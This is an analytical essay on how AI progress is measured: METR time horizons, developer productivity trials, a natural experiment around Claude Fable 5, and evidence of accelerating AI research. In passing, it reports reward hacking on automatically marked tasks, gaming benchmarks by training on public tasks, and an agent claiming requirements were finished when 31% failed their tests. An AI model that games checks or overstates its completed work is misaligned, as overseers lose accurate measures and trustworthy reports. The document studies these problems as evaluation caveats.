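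The shape of the fitted curve can give a better model a shorter time horizon. METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one. A logistic curve that fits the harder tasks well predicts almost certain success on very short ones, so a few failures there make the curve shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50% at longer task lengths, where there is little data to constrain it. It also crosses 80% at shorter task lengths, which is why the same replacement nearly doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours.

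METR also fitted about ten other kinds of curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Nearly all of METR's changes somewhat lowered the 50% horizon for the best models, but it stayed within the published intervals.

A handful of tasks can have just as large an effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a few machine-learning engineering problems. Opus 4.6 solved one of these every time, while the previous Opus model never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is simply good at problems that involve optimising something. If so, the longer horizon is real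 for those problems but overstates what the model can do on other tasks of the same length.

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, had pointed out that only six tasks in the original version were two to four hours long, and that most of those were cybersecurity contests. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. The post does not show that anyone did this, and the later version has more tasks.

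The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every model's estimated horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

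Some of the errors also make horizons too short. METR leaves out attempts that people abandoned or got wrong, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But a failed eight-hour attempt may still be evidence that the task takes more than eight hours, and ErnestScribbler found that counting such attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would make those tasks look too short. The true growth rate would then be higher than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

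### Whether a longer task is a harder one

All of these corrections assume that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time.

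The relationship between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for a model was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly harder for a model than one that takes three. A model whose horizon rose from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

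Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard method did on all 12 of their measures. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the criticism changes how to read the rise of 2023 and 2024 more than it changes recent figures. They do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

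Their method also gives each model an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with a squared correlation of 0.996. METR may therefore have been measuring general ability at these tasks rather well, but the label "minutes" is misleading in the flat region.

In its March analysis, METR had already called human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models" and listed separate difficulty estimates among the improvements it had not yet made. It had also tried flexible curves, fitting a separate one to each model, but these did not predict better. Nguyen and Fithian got their improvement by fitting one curve shape to all models at once.

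Nguyen and Fithian's most important warning is that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks over 30 hours, which are longer than those they studied. If it levels off again, a modest improvement in AI could raise horizons from one week to one month. If it rises more steeply, real progress could look like stagnation. This matters in practice because METR's November version includes longer tasks. They suggest publishing a plot of difficulty against the time humans take alongside every set of horizons.

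*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay by Gregory Lewis from August 2026, argues that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, one that would represent the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. Under METR's own formula, for example, if time horizons double at a constant rate, the log-odds of success on any fixed task rise in a straight line. The same results therefore look exponential in hours and linear in log-odds, and nothing in the data makes either axis the true one. The doubling time still describes how task lengths grow, but the claim that "AI ability is growing exponentially" needs a further argument about how much ability an extra hour represents.

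A time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compared it with a different curve, in which the success rate falls exponentially as the time humans need increases. The two curves gave much the same ranking of models and horizons of similar magnitude. The paper still treats those horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of human baseline, not as fixed properties of the models.

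### Self-contained tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. In its first paper, METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which have more of the complications of ordinary work. It later found that their performance dropped substantially when people, rather than a program, judged the whole result. Similarly, project maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests. Models also fell short of people on the judgement tasks in the November update.

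Automatic marking also allows reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, checks some by hand, and has several people review the flagged runs before it changes any scores. When it revised its tasks in January 2026, it changed or removed some that had been easy to exploit. A hack that nobody notices still counts as a success, and because there are few results on the longest tasks, a small number of unnoticed hacks there could change the horizon considerably.

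*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds the widest gap, comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data on work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's own estimate for the same models and 41 times Google's. For the best models as of 1 September 2026, Naam's extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data give about 12 minutes.

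Naam converted the larger numbers in this comparison from an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, so they are not METR measurements. The 80% threshold also exaggerates the gap if many real requests are unclear or impossible. If a quarter of even the shortest requests fail for such reasons, no model can reach 80% success at any task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. Still, a factor of 33 is far larger than any of the statistical corrections, which suggests that the kind of task matters more than how METR fits its curve.

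Agents can also finish longer tasks than their measured time horizon suggests. Cotra points out that by early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run). Either would have taken a person weeks or months, far beyond the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6. The results were imperfect, and the agents had unusually precise specifications. Cotra thinks agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on work of that kind.

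Cotra also wonders whether the measure still makes sense for tasks of several weeks. A team can split a month-long software project into parts, but it can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. Most projects that take years consist of many shorter tasks. One of Cotra's colleagues has therefore proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

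If long projects were just collections of short ones, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra expects this to work for a surprising number of software projects, but probably not all. People who build something together benefit from understanding the whole of it, and splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months.

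## Whether stronger models help software developers get more done

METR's time horizons describe agents working alone. A developer who uses an agent also has to explain the task, wait, and check and correct the result, which can take longer than writing the code by hand. Researchers therefore have to study developers at work to find out whether AI helps them get more done.

### METR's trial of early 2025

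The best-known study of this kind found that AI slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

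Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If AI was an option, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. METR defined the effect of AI as

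(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, so a job that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

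Developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so they could not appear more productive by splitting the same work into more pieces. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so a study that measured productivity by counting lines could easily have reported a gain.

The developers did not notice that they were slower with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI.

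Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some support for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, their code was large and complex, the models were unreliable, and the models lacked undocumented knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. With only 16 developers, the trial could not establish how much each factor contributed. The researchers caution that AI might speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

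### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

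Neither result is clearly different from zero, and both probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves no time on seven of them but cuts the other three to ten minutes each, saving 25% of the developer's time overall. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the experiment, it will show no saving.

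METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to have AI use assigned at random. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the same data, starts from an overall speed-up of about 6%. It reaches 20% by choosing values that favour large gains, to test how large a speed-up selection could hide, and does not present 20% as a best guess.

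METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials with fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

The 19% slowdown is out of date, since later models can finish far longer tasks. A few months after taking part, one developer wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that newer models had made a slowdown much harder to believe. The follow-up's estimates are also out of date, because they describe the tools of late 2025.

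The developers' misjudgement still matters because much of the evidence on newer tools comes from self-reports. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but across three questions about the value of their work, the median reported gain was only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

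Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

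### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

METR's trials compared AI with no AI. By 2026, many developers were instead deciding whether to switch from one strong model to a slightly stronger one. A US export control directive inadvertently made it possible to study such a switch when it forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. Access returned 19 days later.

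Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treated the suspension as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing for some people but not others. Anthropic's Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model used. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers on GitHub who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. When they lost access, most moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared the 297 with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and whose pull requests never named Fable 5.

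The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua estimated the effect of Fable 5 with a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, the merge rate of Fable 5 users falls from 94% to 91% when they lose the model, while the comparison group's rate falls from 93% to 92% over the same days. Something else, such as a holiday, may have lowered both rates by one percentage point, so Hua would attribute only the remaining two points to the loss of Fable 5. The method assumes that, without the suspension, both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount.

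Hua's statistical model extends this to every developer and every day:

merged or not = developer's usual rate + effect of the day + effect of the phase + noise

The phase effect covers only Fable 5 users and compares the suspension with the three days before it and the two weeks after. On average, the merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had access to Fable 5, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

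As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5 came out. Nobody had the model in either period, so the true effect should be zero. The estimate was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the estimate shows that the method can produce a difference larger than 1.4 points by chance.

Hua then looked at five ordinary upgrades, comparing the same developers' pull requests in the week before each release and the week after it.

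| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro, points | Change in merge rate, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 | −9.7 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.9 |

Together the five upgrades changed the merge rate by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. Hua also counted merged pull requests per week around six upgrades. The count for developers who switched rose 2.4% relative to those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

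### How much the null result rules out

The title of Hua's paper is stronger than its evidence, partly because merge rates had little room to rise. During the suspension, only about 8% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests went unmerged. If Fable 5 had halved that share, the merge rate would have risen by about four points, which Hua's interval does not rule out. The upgrades provide a tighter limit. Before them, 5.5% of pull requests went unmerged, so halving that share would have added nearly three points, and the interval for the upgrades excludes a gain that large.

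Hua also checked outcomes with more room to improve. Developers merged about three-quarters of pull requests within an hour. That share did not change with access to Fable 5, although the interval runs from −5.8 to +5.8 points. The number of pull requests merged per week has no ceiling, so it is the best answer to this objection.

A merge is also a weak sign of quality in this sample. Hua examined 2,019 of the pull requests and found that authors had merged 95% of them themselves. In 90% of cases, no other account had approved the change. A merge shows only that the author considered the work finished, so Hua's data do not measure whether Fable 5 wrote code that independent reviewers, such as the maintainers in METR's patch study, would have liked better.

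The Fable 5 users had little time with the model, and three days may be too short to discover what it can do or to give it a larger project. After access returned, only 27% of their pull requests named Fable 5, and for the first week subscribers could use no more than half of their usage limit on it. Hua adjusted for this partial use and estimated a gain of 2.7 points per pull request that used Fable 5. The interval runs from −2.6 to +8.0, so a sizeable benefit is possible.

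The data also leave out most work done with Claude Code, since only about 1% of merged pull requests made with it mention the model in their description. Hua repeated the suspension analysis on all pull requests by the same developers and got an estimate of +0.5 points, but few of those pull requests mentioned Fable 5, so any effect would be diluted.

A corrected typo and a major new feature each count as one merge, so developers might have used the stronger model for harder or more valuable work and merged the same number of pull requests. After the upgrades, Hua found no clear change in the length of descriptions, the number of files they mentioned or the share of new features. These are rough measures of difficulty and don't measure value. The study also doesn't measure how long developers spent on each task, so it would miss any time they saved but didn't use to merge more pull requests.

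The study is good evidence against a large jump in output in the first week after an upgrade, but much weaker evidence against small gains that add up. A 5% gain is well inside the interval for a single upgrade. Anthropic upgraded Opus five times between February and September 2026, and a developer who merged 5% more after each upgrade would be merging 28% more by the end.

Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. The high merge rates before the upgrades fit that explanation. If it is right, a stronger model will help more once developers hand over harder work, and they may take longer than a week to do so.

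### Studies that find gains

Other studies find large gains, but they mostly compare developers who use AI tools with developers who don't. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines Microsoft's early-2026 rollout of two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Engineers there already had AI in their code editors, so the study measures what the newer agents added.

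The researchers took engineers who used an agent in the first full week of January and estimated how many pull requests they would have merged without it. They based the estimate on 15 months of earlier data and the output of engineers who never used either tool. Over the next 16 weeks, these engineers merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. The researchers also tested the method by pretending that the rollout had happened in October 2025. A sound method should find little or no change in that test, and theirs found a change of −1.1%.

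However, engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and the most eager may have been about to get more done anyway, so the researchers also compared each engineer's own weeks. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. Engineers may also use agents more in weeks when they have many small, easy changes to make, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues don't treat the pattern as proof that agents caused the increase. They work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

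Randomised field experiments avoid the problem of self-selection. The best-known ones, by Cui and colleagues, offered some developers at companies an earlier kind of tool that suggests code as they type. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a gain of roughly 26% from that work. Hua notes that at one company only 44% of the developers offered the tool adopted it within 29 weeks, so the researchers had to infer its effect on users from the effect of the offer.

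These results are compatible with Hua's. An agent may help a great deal compared with no agent, while the next model adds little to the tasks developers already delegate. The METR trial also differed by testing older tools on people who knew their code unusually well, and by timing fixed tasks. Pull request counts can rise because people work faster, but also because they work longer hours, take on easier jobs or split their work into smaller pieces.

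### From more code to finished software

One way around this problem is to count things that are harder to inflate. Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's usage data for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people secretly used AI. Developers made 40% more commits (saved sets of changes) with AI suggestions as they typed, 140% more when they also used interactive agents, and 180% more with agents that work unattended.

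The gain was much smaller for finished products. The same developers worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. The same method showed very small effects for two tools that don't use AI, so the matching probably did not create the gains.

The 180% figure is an average of individual percentage changes, which gives great weight to people who had produced little before. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although together they produce only 11% more. The results for releases also come from a much smaller group, because the calculation includes only developers who had published at least one release shortly before adopting the tool.

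Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the output of the previous stage by A while human effort stays the same, their estimates imply that the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on what it receives. The powers of −3 and −1/3 follow from an estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare the release. The formula assumes that people don't shift their effort to the stages where it is most needed, so real gains could be larger.

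Company data suggest that code review is the main obstacle. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms through Jellyfish, a service that companies use to track their engineering teams. They again used difference-in-differences, comparing firms that adopted AI at different times. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks the firms completed did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Larger tasks could have hidden a gain, but Chen and Stratton found no sign that tasks had grown.

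Reviews took longer after the firms adopted agents. Reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. The extra code therefore made more work for reviewers, and some of the time that agents saved in writing code went into checking it.

Even software that is released to the public may attract few users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, but had changed little on SourceForge, an older download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four. The data do not show whether this was because many of the extra apps were not very good or because people had not yet found them.

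## AI research work, in delegated tasks and tests of judgement

The companies that build coding agents also use them to build the next ones. Some of that work is easy to check, such as making a training script run faster, but some can't be checked quickly, such as deciding which of ten ideas deserves a month of computing time. AI research is therefore a good test of whether gains on checkable tasks extend to the rest of the job.

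OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computation a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 working days for every day of human work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest daily bills at $23,000 by November.

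Researchers also contributed code faster and ran more experiments each. But OpenAI's computing power had grown, and that alone lets people run more experiments. Agent running time is an even weaker measure of progress, because an agent that spends all day on a failed fix adds as many hours as one that spends all day on a successful fix. OpenAI therefore also estimated how often agents completed the tasks researchers gave them.

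### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI published newer estimates in November 2026, in a second report with the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
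| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied even more between kinds of work. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers. If monitoring requests are shorter, length may explain part of the difference. But people can test and time serving code, so the 25% doesn't fit the rule that agents succeed wherever a program can check the result.

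OpenAI explained in September that it had used an AI agent as a classifier to judge from the available evidence whether each task had succeeded. It grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would need; most of the human times for METR's longest tasks are also estimates. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and those that remained may be easier than the ones it excluded. The classifier could also count failures as successes if it relied on an agent's own account of its work. In SWE-CoWork, 31% of the requirements that Opus 5.5 listed as finished failed their tests.

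Counting only tasks finished without intervention lowers the success rates. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% that agents finished alone would mean that more than 70% succeeded with or without help. Agents probably needed less help by October, so the true figure may be lower. But many tasks outside the 35% were probably not failures for the researcher, because a correction or an extra piece of information was enough to finish them.

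The rise since March is also harder to interpret than a rise on a fixed benchmark, because researchers change what they delegate. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and more complex tasks as the year went on. If they chose harder tasks within each time band, the figures understate how much the agents improved. Researchers may also have learned which requests agents handle well and how to word them, which would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same.

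OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the text was for research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. During 2026, attendance fell at sessions that several teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

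High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text. A decision takes fewer words than a program, so this share understates how much agents contribute to planning. However, OpenAI also reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. The success rates in the table are therefore mostly for work that somebody had already decided was worth doing.

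### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers some of the judgement that OpenAI's figures mostly leave out. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is open-ended work that people also find difficult. A designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a model could pass without having the ability being tested, and running a program can't confirm that the result is a good test.

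Newsroom America, summarising a story in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The same article quotes METR as rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements conflict unless an evaluation could meet METR's bar without being useful, for example if the bar was a minimum standard for a competent attempt. METR's own wording is better evidence than a paraphrase of a paraphrase, and it describes a clear improvement, though only to a marginal level.

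That result is more discouraging if the same staff would often find a human design useful. Many benchmarks designed by people also have serious faults. A fair comparison would have METR's researchers score designs by people and by models without knowing which were which.

In the other judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which it had already used in its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes the dataset as 763 critiques of 287 positions, with scores from one reference rater.

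Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) explain how they built a collection of this kind, with 951 critiques, in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. It covers questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but on which argument can still make progress. For example, people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good. So the raters score each critique of a position from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is to the position, how successfully it attacks that target and whether its claims are correct. They also give an overall score.

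One position in the collection is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise is only about what somebody believes. Three human raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9 for strength. A better critique is aimed at the second premise, because calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters scored it between 0.95 and 1.

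Cooper and colleagues score a model mainly by whether it puts the critiques of a position in the same order as a human rater. For each position,

error = total human score difference over the wrongly ordered pairs ÷ number of pairs

Suppose a person scores three critiques 1.0, 0.35 and 0, and a model wrongly ranks the second above the first. Those two scores differ by 0.65, and dividing by the number of pairs, three, gives an error of about 0.22. Ranking the third above the second instead would give an error of only about 0.12, because the person saw less difference between them.

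Emery Cooper scored nearly all the critiques, and the published ranking of models uses Cooper's scores as the reference, so a model can lose marks for a reasonable difference of opinion. Other people rated some of the same critiques, which makes it possible to check how much human raters differ, and in the Aunt Dahlia case they barely differed.

The choice of critiques probably favours people over models. Cooper and colleagues had models write many critiques and added some on which their best AI judges disagreed, because those were hard for models. As with Humanity's Last Exam, that selection lowers the models' scores. But a model could also raise its score by recognising the style of a critique, since long critiques by the researchers themselves are almost always strong and model-written ones are mostly weak.

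Among 2025 models, those with greater general ability also judged arguments better. Letting a model reason at length before answering did not usually help, although it had brought large gains in mathematics and coding. This difference is some evidence that skills learned from training on checkable answers transfer only weakly to judging arguments like these. It may not hold for late-2026 models, which have had much more training of every kind.

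### How much faster research has become

Even if people keep making the main decisions, agents could speed up the rest of the work. To measure this, METR has tried giving every participant the same task, so that nobody can withhold the tasks they most want AI to help with. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, run as fast as possible.

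Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Hua had found no clear gain in merged pull requests when developers moved to a stronger model. The results may differ partly because a script can always be made a little faster, whereas nearly all the pull requests Hua studied were already being merged. The pilot covers a single task with an exact measure of success, and METR already suspected that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at optimisation compared with other work of the same length. The speed-up on a typical research task may therefore be well below 1.8 times.

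METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at a whole company instead. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, as well as its own analyses of AI speed-ups and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

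AI alone need not have doubled the speed of research. If AI multiplied the pace by 1.4 and everything else, such as extra computing power, multiplied it by another 1.4, the pace would roughly double, and AI would be responsible for about half of the acceleration. METR's "most" implies that AI's effect was somewhat larger than 1.4 times, or smaller if the true acceleration is near the bottom of the interval.

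The public part of the case relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores. "Twice as fast" means that the index rose twice as much per month. As with hours on METR's chart, that need not mean twice the gain in ability. The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times and made the single jump a less convincing explanation.

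Outsiders cannot check much of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on missing material. Anthropic said it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible for details of how it trains its models, but readers still have to rely on METR's account of the strongest part of the case. METR reports that, even with full access, it found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted evidence.

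The redactions matter most for predicting future progress. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, along with other material. In its September report, OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main limit on progress. These are likely to include the judgement tasks on which models still do worst.

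METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's August report that the company's models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, goes further and reads the new assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

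### Why internal horizons are so much shorter than METR's

Agents' failure on most four-hour tasks seems hard to reconcile with an assessment that AI research is speeding up so much. By Naam's figures, the internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which published its data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The horizons predicted from benchmarks for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, or between six and seven hours.

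The two October percentages for OpenAI give a rough check on Naam's figure of 12 minutes. If each band is treated as a single task of middling length (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's curve drawn through 46% and 35% crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Rounding in the percentages could put the 80% figure between 13 and 21 minutes, and the figure is an extrapolation far below the shortest task in either band. Still, it is close enough to Naam's to suggest that the internal 80% horizon is well under an hour.

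Naam's predicted horizons may be too long, because they come from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, and not from METR's own tests. But METR's direct measurements limit how far off they could be. Opus 4.6, released in February, had an 80% horizon of just over an hour, more than five times OpenAI's 12 minutes. If 80% horizons doubled every 4.3 months, in line with METR's trend, a model as strong for its time in October would have reached about four hours. Replacing Naam's six to seven hours with four shrinks the gap by a factor of less than two.

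METR's figures for how long tasks take humans could also be wrong. But even if they made its time horizons 2.3 times too long, the factor ErnestScribbler calculated, correcting for that would reduce a 33-fold gap only to 14-fold.

Impossible requests could explain more. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, because an idea doesn't work or a necessary file is missing, whereas METR tries to remove broken tasks from its tests. The next table repeats the calculation from the October percentages, assuming that the same share of requests is impossible in both time bands.

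| Impossible requests | 80% horizon on the rest | Remaining gap to Naam's benchmark figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 24-fold |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 15-fold |
| 20% | 44 minutes | 9-fold |
| 30% | 1.3 hours | 5-fold |
| 40% | 2.4 hours | 3-fold |

Nobody has published the true share. It can't exceed 21% for monitoring training runs, since agents succeeded at 79% of those requests, but it could be higher for more experimental work. OpenAI also excluded uncertain outcomes, which should have removed some hopeless cases. A share of 20% seems high but possible. Together with the correction for the index, it would leave a gap of about five.

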